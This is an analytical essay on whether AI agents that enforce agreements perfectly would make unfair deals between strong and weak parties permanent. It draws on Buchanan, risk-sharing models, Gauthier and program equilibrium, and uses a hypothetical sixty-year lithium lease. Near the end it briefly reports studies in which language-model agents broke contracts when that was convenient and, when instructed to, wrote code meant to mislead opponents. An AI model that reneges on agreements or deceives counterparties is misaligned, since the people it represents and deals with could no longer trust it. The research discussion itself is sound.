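# Perfect enforcement and the permanence of unfair agreements between parties represented by AI agents

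## The question, and what "perfect enforcement" means

An agreement between a strong party and a weak one tends to favour the strong one. Many such agreements did not survive on their original terms. The weaker side gained strength and demanded new terms, or it stopped complying, or the people under the agreement rebelled, or enforcement weakened. AI systems may come to negotiate agreements, watch for breaches and carry out the terms without further human decisions. If they do this well enough, an agreement that a party accepted because it was weak could hold for as long as its text provides, however much the parties change.

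Suppose a small country has a large lithium deposit but will run out of money within a month. A much richer neighbour offers cash now and 4 percent of the revenue in return for a sixty-year lease on the deposit. Each government negotiates through a capable AI system that is loyal to it. The small country's system approaches every other buyer and lender, finds none who can pay in time, and rightly advises the government to sign. From then on, other AI systems run the lease. They weigh the ore, release the payments and control the loading equipment at the port, which serves only the neighbour's ships. If the small country taxes the mine above the agreed rate, the systems deduct the excess from its next payment.

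Forty years later, lithium sells for ten times the old price, the small country is solvent, and nobody who signed the lease is still in office. A government in that position would once have had some way to get a better share, but this one has nothing to threaten the other party with, and the lease has twenty years left.

### The hope behind such deals

An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates or acts for a person, firm or state (its principal) and pursues that principal's aims. Both delegates in the lithium case are loyal, so the case does not depend on an AI system having goals of its own.

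Some economists and technologists expect a great deal from such delegates because they could make private bargaining easier. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and its neighbour could strike a deal that leaves both better off, without a regulator. In practice, people cannot find one another, haggling takes time, and enforcement is expensive. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs, and *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, expects AI agents to cut them dramatically. Seb Krier imagines the results in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), an essay he wrote in a personal capacity while leading a policy team at Google DeepMind. A delivery truck's delegate would see a price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pay it or take another route. Ten thousand residents near a factory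 could form a bargaining coalition almost at once, whereas today the effort and expense of organising usually stop them.

The hope for win-win coalitions depends on enforcement. *gradual paths to collective flourishing*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists among the conditions for such coalitions a technology that creates "justified trust that agreements will be upheld". *Convergence and Compromise*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, similarly relies on "iron-clad contracts" between groups that do not trust each other.

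The gains from binding agreements could be very large. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers the United States and China before either knows who will pull ahead in AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task at least as well as a person.) Suppose each controls 10 units of resources now, the winner of the race will control 10,000 and the loser 1, and each is equally likely to win. If each side's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so that every tenfold increase is equally valuable, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units. A treaty that splits the 10,000 evenly gives each side 5,000, which is fifty times as much. Once one side discovers that it could take everything, something has to keep it to the treaty, and Forethought suggests automated monitoring and enforcement.

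The weaker party has a particular reason to want perfect enforcement. Krier describes a problem he credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu, that those who hold power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it tomorrow, because nobody stands above the sovereign to enforce the promise. In the lithium case, the neighbour could stop paying in year ten and keep the mine, and the small country might have no court able to compel it. Automatic payments remove that danger. Without them, the promise of sixty years of revenue would have been worth much less at signing.

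### What makes an agreement unfair

An unfair agreement is one whose terms one side accepted because the other had more power at the time. This definition covers how the terms came about and leaves open what a just division would have been. People disagree about that. Some want an equal split, others want a split in proportion to what each side contributes, and others accept any terms that leave both sides better off than no deal, as the lithium lease easily does.

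Much of the power in a negotiation comes from the parties' disagreement points, meaning what each receives if the negotiation fails. Without a deal, the small country would have defaulted within the month, while the neighbour would have bought lithium elsewhere at a somewhat higher price. A party's outside option is what it could get by leaving or breaking the agreement, before any penalty. In year one the small country's outside option was hardly better than the lease, since no other buyer had money ready. By year forty it is an auction at ten times the price. The better a party's outside option, the more it wants to revise the agreement. An enforcer counteracts this by penalising a party that leaves or breaks the agreement, or by preventing it from doing so.

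Forethought's US–China example shows how much the disagreement point matters. If one side has a 5 percent chance of winning the race instead of 50, then by the same arithmetic its gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 1.6 units or so, and its rival's gamble is worth about 6,300. Any treaty that gives the weaker side between 1.6 and roughly 3,700 of the 10,000 units is then better for both sides than no treaty, so the weaker side would be right to sign one that gives it 50.

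A party may sign willingly but from a weak position. Krier, who is optimistic about these markets, concedes this with the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes compromise bargains as "necessarily weighted by power", whatever people feel about everyone deserving an equal say. Courts can release a party on grounds of duress, mistake or unconscionability (terms so lopsided that a court will not uphold them), but only in fairly extreme cases, and a shortage of money would not ordinarily qualify. Stronger parties can also worsen the other side's disagreement point on purpose. Binding commitments can be used for extortion as well as trade, as Forethought acknowledges in its discussion of threats, because someone who can credibly commit to destroying what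 another person values can demand something for not doing it.

The weaker side may not notice that it got a worse deal. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees, who gave instructions beforehand and did not step in. In the run whose deals were carried out, everyone was represented by Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, and the models struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a scale where 4 favours neither side. The participants were volunteers trading odds and ends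 with colleagues, and nobody had to honour a deal that Haiku made. Still, the gap came from the quality of the agent alone, and differences in money and arms would add to it.

A drawback of defining unfairness by power is that it makes almost every agreement slightly unfair, since the parties rarely have exactly equal power. The serious cases are those where equally powerful parties would have agreed to very different terms.

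### The worry, in five steps

The case against strict enforcement of such agreements has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Weaker parties have often got unfair agreements revised.
2. They could do so because enforcement was imperfect.
3. AI agents could make enforcement nearly perfect.
4. Nothing else would replace the routes of revision that this closes.
5. So the division of power on the day of signing would persist.

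Unfair agreements have been revised in four ways. In renegotiation, the stronger party consents to new terms, usually because refusing has become worse for it than conceding. In defection, the weaker party stops performing or withdraws, and faces whatever penalty follows. In a revolt, people who live under the terms use force against the party that gains from them, or against their own government for having signed. In decay of enforcement, the enforcer (whoever or whatever detects breaches and applies the consequences) runs short of money, will or means, which requires no decision by the weaker party.

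Legal scholars have made the same claim about imperfect enforcement of law in general. In *The right to break the law?*, Custers (2023) argues that occasional disobedience shows when a rule has stopped being fair, and that a legal system without any disobedience loses this signal. He extends the argument to contracts. A party to a paper contract can strike out a clause before signing, or quietly ignore one afterwards, and sometimes nobody minds. A "technocontract", whose terms the technology itself carries out, allows neither. Custers relies mainly on an analogy with evolutionary biology, in which small deviations supply the variation that selection works on. The analogy makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is.

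Almost perfect enforcement by AI agents would require systems that do not exist yet. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that two countries could in principle bind themselves indefinitely through an AGI-enforced treaty. They would need to verify that every military and law-enforcement AI on both sides had the treaty's terms among its goals, which would require a much better ability to read the inner workings of AI systems. A related proposal, treaty-following AI, would have each state's own agents refuse orders that break the treaty. Today's agents are far from this. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that current language-model agents negotiated worse contracts than a simple concession rule did, and then broke them when that was convenient. The paper concludes that compliance will need real institutional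 incentives. Its result is evidence against relying on the agents' good faith, but it does not show what a separate enforcer could achieve.

The premise that nothing else would replace the lost routes is the easiest to doubt. Krier expects delegates to make even basic entitlements "cheap to renegotiate", and if the difficulty of negotiating was what prevented fairer terms, AI removes that obstacle. In the lithium case, however, negotiating was never the obstacle. The neighbour's delegate can consider a request for a larger share in a millisecond and will still refuse it. Easier renegotiation helps where both sides can gain from a change, but the stronger side gains nothing from a pure transfer to the weaker one unless refusing would hurt it. Outside shocks might do more for the small country. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, reviews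 what unsettled governments in the past, including foreign intervention, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion, and argues that each could matter much less in a world with AGI. But several of those arguments assume a world government or a single dominant power, and neither backs a lease between two countries among many.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. An agreement's terms can persist while power shifts. The small country could grow rich from something other than lithium, and the lease would then be an irritation. A treaty that divides all future resources is different, because it fixes what power consists of. A division can also last without an agreement. MacAskill points out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that if defending territory became far easier than seizing it, the initial distribution could last indefinitely.

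### Four properties under one name

Perfect enforcement is the limiting case in which the enforcer detects every breach and either prevents it or ensures that the party in breach loses more than it gains. Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, applied the term to red-light cameras and to the web crawlers that record companies used to find illegal copies. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2010) collects the early objections. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain feared that perfect enforcement would lock in mistakes. Lawrence Lessig observed that nobody can practise civil disobedience once a system has made the forbidden act impossible. The post gives the example of Rosa Parks, who could not have defied segregation on a bus that enforced it perfectly. It also repeats Zittrain's challenge to the objectors, asking whether anyone who could make murder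 impossible would decline to do so. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents' capacity for enforcement to both strengthen and undermine legal institutions.

Part of this disagreement comes from running together four properties that an agreement can have separately.

Complete detection means that every breach is discovered. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arms relied on satellites and on-site inspections, and detection was good for the weapons that these could count. But violations carried no automatic penalty, so each government had to decide for itself how to respond.

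Automatic execution means that payments and penalties take effect without anyone having to decide on them. A tenant's standing order executes automatically, paying the rent on the first of every month, but it has no resistance to override because the tenant can cancel it in a minute.

Resistance to override means that neither party, nor an outsider such as a court, can stop the enforcement mechanism. For example, a program might hold a buyer's money and pay the supplier on 1 March, with no way for either of them to stop it. It would pay even if the goods never arrived, because it cannot detect whether they did.

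An agreement is irrevocable if it cannot end or change without the consent of every party. A one-year lease with an electronic lock, automatic debits and no appeal comes about as close to perfect enforcement as a lease can, but it is not irrevocable, because the tenant is free after twelve months. A treaty of perpetual friendship with no exit clause offers no lawful way out, but a government that abandons it may face no penalty.

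Only the first three belong to perfect enforcement, and even there execution need not be automatic, since a court that never failed would have the same effect. Irrevocability comes from an agreement's terms. The lithium lease is such a burden in year forty because it runs for sixty years and has no review clause. Under a five-year lease enforced by the same sensors and port equipment, the small country would have returned to negotiations with money in its treasury. The legal scholars' complaint needs the same correction, because a legislature can repeal a law that nobody can break. But two states have no legislature above them, so once a treaty without an end date is in force, only the stronger state can release the weaker one.

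Lock-in is a broader idea than irrevocability. *AGI and Lock-in* defines it as an event that sharply narrows the possible outcomes for some feature of the long-run future. The philosopher Toby Ord had defined it by whether key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid that wording because it requires deciding who counts as able to make the change, which is awkward when the enforcers are AI systems built to oppose change. Their definition also covers cases where a stronger party could agree to fairer terms at any time but predictably never will.

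## Why terms follow power when enforcement is weak

A party that profits from an old agreement usually offers fairer terms because keeping the old ones has become risky, rather than out of kindness, and that risk depends on enforcement. The economist James Buchanan built a theory of political order on this idea in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He wanted to explain why people respect one another's rights, without assuming that they start out equal or care about justice.

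### Buchanan's renegotiation expectations

The book's fourth chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, begins with two people on an island without law. Each divides his effort between producing food, guarding it and raiding the other's store. Eventually neither can do better by dividing his effort differently. Buchanan, using Winston Bush's term, calls what each person then has the "natural distribution". It can be very unequal, because people differ in how well they produce, guard and raid. It is also wasteful, because guarding and raiding produce no food. Both people therefore gain if they agree to do less guarding and raiding.

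Buchanan gives a numerical example of this in the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*. In the natural distribution, A has 10 units and B has 2. Disarmament saves enough effort to give each 5 more, so they settle at 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to think that B has caught up, and that without the agreement each would now have about 6. A may then willingly accept a new division of 13 and 9 because he has become vulnerable. If the agreement broke down now, he would lose 9 units and B would lose only 1.

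Buchanan claims that people mostly comply with an agreement without much policing if their rights under it fall within their "renegotiation expectations", the range of terms they could reasonably expect if they negotiated it afresh. He imagines a founding generation in which only 0.001 percent of behaviour violates the agreement. The founders' sons never promised anything, and some of them could win better terms in a new negotiation, so with the same spending on enforcement the figure rises to 0.01 percent. The community can then spend more on enforcement or renegotiate the terms. Buchanan thinks spending more may be extremely difficult, which in practice leaves renegotiation.

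The percentages are invented, and Buchanan points out a gap in the argument. Someone with good terms who expects to escape punishment has the same kind of economic reason to cheat as someone with bad terms, so self-interest alone does not explain why bad terms produce more violations. They do so because people feel less bound by them and because the enforcer may become less willing to punish those who break them.

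The enforcer matters most in large groups. Two people can keep each other honest because each knows that if he cheats, the other will too. In a community of a hundred, one person's cheating hardly affects what the rest do, so everyone is tempted to cheat and the members appoint an enforcer. Buchanan extends his example to three people, A, B and C, who represent such a community. Their agreement raises their shares from the natural distribution of 10, 2 and 2 to 15, 7 and 7. Later, A believes that a breakdown would leave each of them with 6. He concedes nothing as long as he trusts the enforcer's power and willingness to act, but he starts to concede when he suspects that the enforcer will become reluctant to punish B and C.

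So the weaker members' growing strength wins them better terms only if it weakens the resolve to enforce the old ones. Buchanan accepts that a sufficiently determined government can maintain "almost any set of rights", but he expects a democratic government to find this harder as the rights move further from what large numbers of people could win. The enforcement he considers ideal, however, would not depend on anyone's resolve. In *Constitutional Contract* he writes that enforcement might ideally "be mechanically programmed in advance of law violation", so that the sanction follows automatically once someone has established the facts. He wanted to stop judges from rewriting rights while claiming to enforce them. A mechanical enforcer would also remove the reluctance that leads A to concede, and A would keep his 15 units.

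Some claims stop matching their holders' strength sooner than others. A skilled worker takes her skills into any new negotiation, so her position there would probably resemble her current one. Someone who inherits a mine may have a claim that doesn't match what he could defend or bargain for himself. Buchanan therefore expects owners of land and other non-human assets, who would have more to fear from a breakdown, to be more willing than skilled workers to support a major revision of rights. The lithium lease is a claim to a non-human asset, a deposit inside another country's borders.

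### Full and limited commitment

Buchanan describes pressure on terms but does not say how far they will move. Economists who study risk sharing have worked this out more exactly, using models in which two parties insure each other against bad years.

Take two farming households whose harvests vary. If neither can ever leave the arrangement (full commitment), the efficient agreement maximises a weighted sum of their utilities,

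w_A · u(c_A) + w_B · u(c_B),

where c is what a household consumes and w is its weight, which reflects how well it bargained at the start. The solution keeps the ratio of the two households' marginal utilities constant from year to year. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, this means that each household gets a fixed fraction of the combined harvest. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, household A eats 80 percent of the harvest every year, whichever field it came from. If B's land later becomes the best in the district, A still eats 80 percent. The weights stay where signing put them because B has no way to make A reconsider.

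Under limited commitment, a party leaves an agreement whenever it would do better by leaving. Thomas and Worrall (1988) analysed a long-term wage contract between a firm and a worker, either of whom can walk away without penalty and trade at a market wage that varies randomly. The worker dislikes risk and the firm is indifferent to it, so a steady wage would suit them both. But under a steady wage, the worker would quit when the market wage was high enough, and the firm would hire someone cheaper when it was low enough. For each market wage, there is an interval of contract wages that both sides will honour. The contract wage changes only when it falls outside the current interval, and then by the smallest amount that brings it back in.

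Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, applied the same reasoning to households that insure each other, and added a penalty for breach. A household that breaks the arrangement loses all future insurance and may also suffer something worse, such as social stigma or a reprimand from the village council. Each household stays as long as

value of staying ≥ outside option − P.

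The value of staying includes the discounted benefits the household expects in later years. The outside option is the value of living on its own harvests from now on, and P is the direct penalty. When one household's constraint binds, meaning that it is about to leave, its weight rises just enough to make it indifferent between staying and leaving. If P is large enough, neither constraint ever binds, and the result is the same as under full commitment.

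### Dividing 100 units

A static example, which treats each year's payoff as the whole value of staying, shows how the penalty for leaving affects B's share. An agreement produces 100 units a year, of which A gets 80 and B gets 20. When they signed, B could have got less than 20 elsewhere and A less than 80. Later B's outside option rises to 35, while A's is 50. Without a penalty, B will leave unless it gets at least 35. A would rather keep 65 than leave with 50, so B's share rises to 35. With a penalty of 10, leaving is worth only 25 to B, so its share rises to 25. With a penalty of 15 or more, B gains nothing by leaving, and its share stays at 20.

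| Outside options (A, B) | Penalty P | A's share | B's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50, 35 | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| 50, 35 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| 50, 35 | 15 or more | 80 | 20 |
| 90, 5 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 90, 5 | 5 | 85 | 15 |
| 90, 5 | 10 or more | 80 | 20 |

Imperfect enforcement can keep the terms fixed as long as the penalty B expects for leaving exceeds what B would gain, which here is 15 units. If B cares only about the average, a penalty of 30 that follows half of all breaches deters it as much as a penalty of 15 that follows every breach. AI enforcement well short of perfect could therefore already prevent revision in most years.

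Perfect enforcement adds protection against large changes. Suppose P stays at 15 and B's outside option rises further, to 45. B's share then has to rise to 30. A fixed penalty holds the terms in place only against changes up to a certain size, and over sixty years changes can be very large. If B's outside option reaches 60 while A's is still 50, the two could get 110 units by separating, compared with 100 by staying together. Without a penalty, the agreement would end. A penalty of 5 on each side is just enough to hold it together, with 55 for B and 45 for A, and a penalty of 40 would keep B at 20. Enforcement strong enough to freeze the division can therefore also preserve an agreement when the parties would get more in total by separating.

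The last three rows of the table show the reverse case, in which A's outside option has risen to 90 and B's is 5. With no penalty for leaving, A demands 90 and gets it, because B would rather have 10 than 5. B's share, which was already poor, falls by half, from 20 to 10. The constraint does not include fairness, so the terms shift toward whichever party gains power. The penalty of 15 that kept B at 20 units in the earlier case would have protected those 20 units here.

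Revision can favour the better-off. In Kocherlakota's model of the United States in the 1980s, enforcement is costly, so the efficient response to the wage changes of that period was to shift consumption towards people with high wages. The wage in Thomas and Worrall's contract can also go down as well as up. Anyone who expects weak enforcement to help the weaker party is therefore assuming that the weaker party's outside option will improve by more than the stronger party's. It did in the lithium case, but a small country whose deposit ran out, or whose ore was no longer in demand, would have benefited from strict enforcement.

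### How long the original terms last

When outside options fluctuate, a brief improvement can have a lasting effect. Suppose that A's outside option varies between 40 and 60 and B's between 10 and 35, with no penalty. B starts with 20. The first time its outside option reaches 35, its share rises to 35. When the outside option falls back to 10, A has no way to reclaim the difference, because a threat to leave and take at most 60 is not credible while A is getting 65. Any split that gives B between 35 and 40 satisfies both parties in every year, so once the terms enter that range they stop moving. (Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of revolt also starts from threats that do not last.)

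*Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, a working paper that preceded Narayana Kocherlakota's 1996 article, proves that if at least one fully efficient arrangement can survive without commitment, every efficient arrangement eventually becomes fully efficient, and the lack of commitment stops mattering. If none can survive, the parties' shares keep changing. According to Ligon and colleagues, the 1996 article mainly aimed to show that in this case there is a single long-run distribution of what the parties can expect. Their original bargain therefore eventually stops affecting the outcome, whereas under full commitment its effect is permanent.

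A penalty enlarges the range of terms that can last. In the fluctuating example, with a penalty of 15 on each side, B will stay for as little as 20 units and A for as little as 45. Every split that gives B between 20 and 55 is therefore stable, including the 20 that B signed for. The penalty keeps in place terms that would otherwise have changed, but it doesn't make them any worse for B than they were at signing.

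Buchanan's example does not quite fit this rule. B has 7 units under the old agreement and would have 6 in anarchy, so he does not want to leave, and a limited-commitment model would keep the split at 15 and 7. Yet A concedes 2 units, because B's disagreement point has improved and a breakdown would now hurt A badly but B only slightly. If they negotiated afresh and again shared the gains equally, each would get 11. A moves only part of the way, to 13 and 9, which makes a breakdown less likely. This concession makes sense if A believes that B might wreck the agreement at a small loss to himself, out of anger or to gain a reputation. On that assumption, weak enforcement leads to more revision than the risk-sharing models predict.

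The evidence for the models comes mostly from villages. If households pooled their risks completely, a family's consumption would depend on the village's total harvest and not on its own. Robert Townsend's data from India came fairly close to full pooling, but a family's own income still affected its consumption. Ligon and colleagues used the same data to test whether limited commitment could explain this effect. They set each household's starting weight from its consumption in the first period, then predicted its later consumption from actual incomes and the updating rule. The model did better than full pooling in all three villages and fully explained how consumption responds to changes in income.

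The model was less accurate about how much each household got. Richer households consumed less than it predicted, so something besides the value of leaving seems to hold their shares down. Ligon and colleagues mention research on India and Pakistan by Foster and Rosenzweig, who found that altruism plays an important part in such arrangements. *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited* finds another problem with the model. Households typically want to leave after a good year, so in groups as large as a village, the model implies that consumption rises more after gains than it falls after losses, which does not match the data. The mismatch disappears when households in the model can form their own, much smaller groups. These results support the basic mechanism, that people who could do better alone get more. But Indian villagers know one another, and altruism may do less to soften the outcome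 between two states with AI delegates.

### Gauthier's masters and slaves

The models represent a party's outside option as a number, whether the party is weak because its harvest failed or because someone is threatening it with a gun. The philosopher David Gauthier thought this difference mattered a great deal to whether an agreement could last. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he considers slavery, which can be described as a bargain that benefits both sides, given that the slave's alternative is worse. But Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, reports Gauthier's reminder that slaves would leave if their masters removed the chains and dismissed the guards.

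Suppose a slave produces 100 units, of which his master leaves him 20, spends 30 on guards and keeps 50. The master could offer to dismiss the guards and split the saving equally, so that the slave keeps 35 and the master 65. Both would be better off than before. But if the slave could produce 90 units on his own, he would have no reason to hand over 65 for nothing once the guards had gone. The agreement looked attractive to him only because of the coercion it was supposed to replace. In the terms of the constraint above, the guards kept his outside option low, and dismissing them raises it to 90 with P at zero.

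Buchanan replied to Gauthier in 1988. He held that the coercion belonged to the lawless situation before the agreement, and that the slave contract "permanently preserve[d] the preagreement advantage of the master". He argued that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative, and that an independent life was never feasible for the slave with the master around. His general theory in *Constitutional Contract* also treats slavery as a disarmament agreement between extremely unequal people. He meant this as an explanation, but thought slavery was plainly unfair.

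Meadowcroft points out that Buchanan also held that people may change established rights only with the agreement of everyone who holds them. If slaveowners have rights under the contract, abolition requires their consent. A government can sometimes buy them out, as Britain did in 1833, which arguably avoided a war. But owners who refuse to sell can keep generation after generation enslaved. Meadowcroft proposes adding a right of exit to Buchanan's theory, so that people can leave an arrangement they find intolerable without the other side's permission. He derives this right from Buchanan's own view that people continually make and remake their lives and their agreements. He would judge an existing arrangement by whether people would stay in it if they could leave.

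The test works well for slavery and less well for long contracts. The small country would fail it in year forty, when it would leave the lithium lease at once if it could. The neighbour would fail it if the price of lithium collapsed and the lease still obliged it to pay. In almost any contract worth enforcing, one side will at some point want to leave, since otherwise there would be no need to enforce it. Meadowcroft contrasts genuinely consensual agreements with those accepted under duress and then maintained by force. Force maintains the lease too, but the small country did not sign it under duress.

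### Narrow compliance and the problem of the baseline

Gauthier's own solution is a disposition he calls narrow compliance, which *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) explains and tries to repair. A narrowly compliant person keeps her agreements but enters only those that give her at least a fair share. A broadly compliant person enters and keeps any agreement that leaves her better off than no cooperation at all. Gauthier assumes that people can usually tell which kind they are dealing with. Broadly compliant people therefore attract partners who demand most of the gains, because those partners know they will get them. If everyone is narrowly compliant, a person who makes excessive demands finds nobody to cooperate with, so people do better by being fair.

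What counts as fair depends on a baseline. Gauthier measures each party's gain from cooperating as a proportion of the largest gain it could have claimed, and chooses the division that makes the smallest of these proportions as large as possible. In the 100-unit example, if A would have 50 without a deal and B would have 10, A could claim at most 90, which leaves B no worse off, and B could claim at most 50. A split of 70 and 30 then gives each party half of its largest possible gain. But Gauthier excludes the effects of coercion from the baseline. If A has 50 only because it takes 20 units a year from B, the proper baseline is 30 each and the fair split is 50 and 50. The actual terms of 80 and 20 are unfair to B under either baseline, so a narrowly compliant B would refuse them.

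Refusing would cost B half its income, since it would get 10 without a deal. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected to Gauthier on these grounds. One person's refusal hardly changes how many others make excessive demands, so each person does better by being broadly compliant, which means accepting poor terms and free-riding on those who refuse. Koons tries to defend Gauthier with a stricter disposition, under which a person also refuses to deal with anyone who would accept unfair terms from someone else. In his three-player game, this makes universal fairness stable, with 5 units for each player. But three other outcomes are also stable, and in each, two players take 4 units while the third accepts 1. A group that starts out exploitative has no obvious way to become fair. The remedy also penalizes the weak. In the lithium case, other countries would refuse to deal with the small one because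 it signed a bad lease when it was about to run out of money.

Koons also disputes Gauthier's baseline, which excludes coercion. Gauthier's side can argue that including coercion would reward people for arming themselves. In Koons's illustration, two people who don't prey on each other get 3 each, but a lone predator gets 4 and leaves the other with 1, so both become predators and end up with 2. Koons answers that a society could calculate what each person would get in a lawless state from their natural abilities alone, ignoring any investment in weapons or defences. Nobody would then gain by arming, but the naturally strong would still receive more. The waste caused by arming therefore doesn't show that fairness requires a baseline free of coercion. Koons adds that a majority can get its way without violence by forming a bloc before the negotiation starts. In his three-player example, two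 players who do this raise their shares from 2 to 3, while the third player's falls from 2 to 1.5, and the result still counts as fair under Gauthier's rule.

### When compliance no longer depends on anyone's will

Gauthier's case against coerced agreements depends on his prediction that people will stop complying when the coercion stops. Automatic enforcement can make that prediction irrelevant. In the earlier example, the master who spent 30 units on guards had a reason to offer his slave 35 units instead of 20, because he hoped to save the cost of guarding him. If machines can do the guarding for 1 unit, the master keeps 79 without offering more. The slave would still leave if he could, so Gauthier remains right that he has no reason of his own to honour the arrangement. But the arrangement no longer depends on his having one, and the master can save almost nothing on guarding by making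 a better offer.

Reliable enforcement also undermines the incentive to be just. In Gauthier's theory, people benefit from becoming trustworthy because others will then cooperate with them, and trustworthy people who insist on fair shares can exclude those who do not. An enforcer gives untrustworthy parties the same access to partners, since nobody has to rely on their character. Greedy parties also gain partners, because someone who accepts poor terms from a weak position cannot back out later. In the numerical example, A can offer B 20 units without worrying about how B will feel when its outside option reaches 35.

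Part of the theory still holds, because someone still has to decide whether to sign. An AI delegate could follow a policy of narrow compliance, refusing any unfair agreement even when signing would help its principal, and other parties might offer better terms if they knew it would refuse. It would have further reason to refuse if it expected the terms to be permanent. But the delegate would have to refuse when its principal is weakest. For the small country, refusing the lease as unfair would have meant default. The delegate would also have only one chance, whereas under weak enforcement a party that signs under pressure can reconsider once the pressure has passed.

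## How AI agents could make an agreement enforce itself

In the 100-unit example, a penalty of 15 was enough to hold B to its original 20 units, but somebody has to impose that penalty. Under an ordinary lease, lawyers write the terms, inspectors visit the site, a court decides whether anyone has broken them, and bailiffs or banks collect what is due. Any of them can be slow, expensive, corrupt or reluctant, and Buchanan's A conceded better terms only when he began to doubt that he could rely on them.

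AI systems that took over the lithium lease would have to do all of this work. The parties first fix the terms in a form that a machine can apply, and each side checks what the other has installed. The systems then observe the mine and the port, decide whether a breach has occurred, and carry out the consequence. Every part also has to withstand attempts to switch it off. Strength at one stage doesn't make up for weakness at another, so a port controller that nobody can override is of little use if someone has tampered with the scales.

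### Fixing the terms

The lease gives the small country 4 percent of the revenue. It may not define revenue when the neighbour's mining company sells the ore to its own battery factory, or provide for an earthquake that closes the port for two years. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* distinguishes two ways a contract can be incomplete. Some terms leave several courses of action open, and others become impossible to satisfy in circumstances nobody foresaw. A court can fill such gaps afterwards by asking what the parties meant, but a simple program does whatever its text implies, even if that means fining the small country for every day the port is closed.

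AI could make very long agreements practical, which would leave fewer gaps. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that AI agents can search enormous texts quickly. Negotiators could therefore write separate obligations for a single military base or undersea cable, rules that take effect only if a certain technology appears, and clauses that close loopholes they expect someone to try. But according to the article, states often lack the time or the diplomats for this, and a longer text can contain more contradictions. The small country had only a month's money left, so it would probably have signed whatever draft the neighbour's delegate produced.

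Current language models are not good at this kind of drafting. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate eleven-week catering contracts in a simulation where prices could jump, food could spoil and deliveries could go missing. In one of the two most volatile settings, only three of the nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides. The models did not include clauses for such events, for example one that lets the supplier make up a shortfall the following week, unless they were told to. When they did add them, the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil. Events over a sixty-year lithium lease would be much harder to foresee.

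### Checking what the other side has installed

Once the text is settled, each side installs software to carry it out, and neither wants to trust the other's account of what that software does. Game theory offers an ideal solution: each program reads the other before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), and the prisoner's dilemma shows how it works. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

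Now let each player submit a program that will choose on its behalf, and give each program the other's code to read. Both players submit these two lines:

1. If the other program's text is identical to this one, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The players don't need a court because the programs themselves carry out the agreement and punish any departure from it.

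Programs like these can also enforce an unequal deal. Suppose A and B agree on a text for each program. If A's program finds that B's has the agreed text, it defects half of the time. If B's program finds that A's has the agreed text, it always cooperates. If either program finds anything else, it defects. On average A gets 4 and B gets 1.5. B would get at most 1 by changing its program, so it does better by keeping the deal. Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs can sustain any achievable division, fair or not, that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

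In practice the two-line program is far too strict, because it defects if the other program's text has a single extra space. A program that analysed the other's behaviour would tolerate such differences, but people have found programs like that hard to write. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which competing programs received each other's code. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

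Language models are better at reading code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. But these programs were fairly simple, and an error rate of about 12 percent would be too high for a treaty to rely on.

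Reading each other's code does not make agents honest either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs for repeated games, with access to the opponent's previous program. Agents instructed to deceive sometimes wrote code mainly to mislead. In a simulation where the more successful types of agent spread, both cooperative and deceptive populations could be stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents that maximised their own score displaced both. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) is more encouraging, since its programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. However, it used toy programs and acknowledges a large gap between these and language models.

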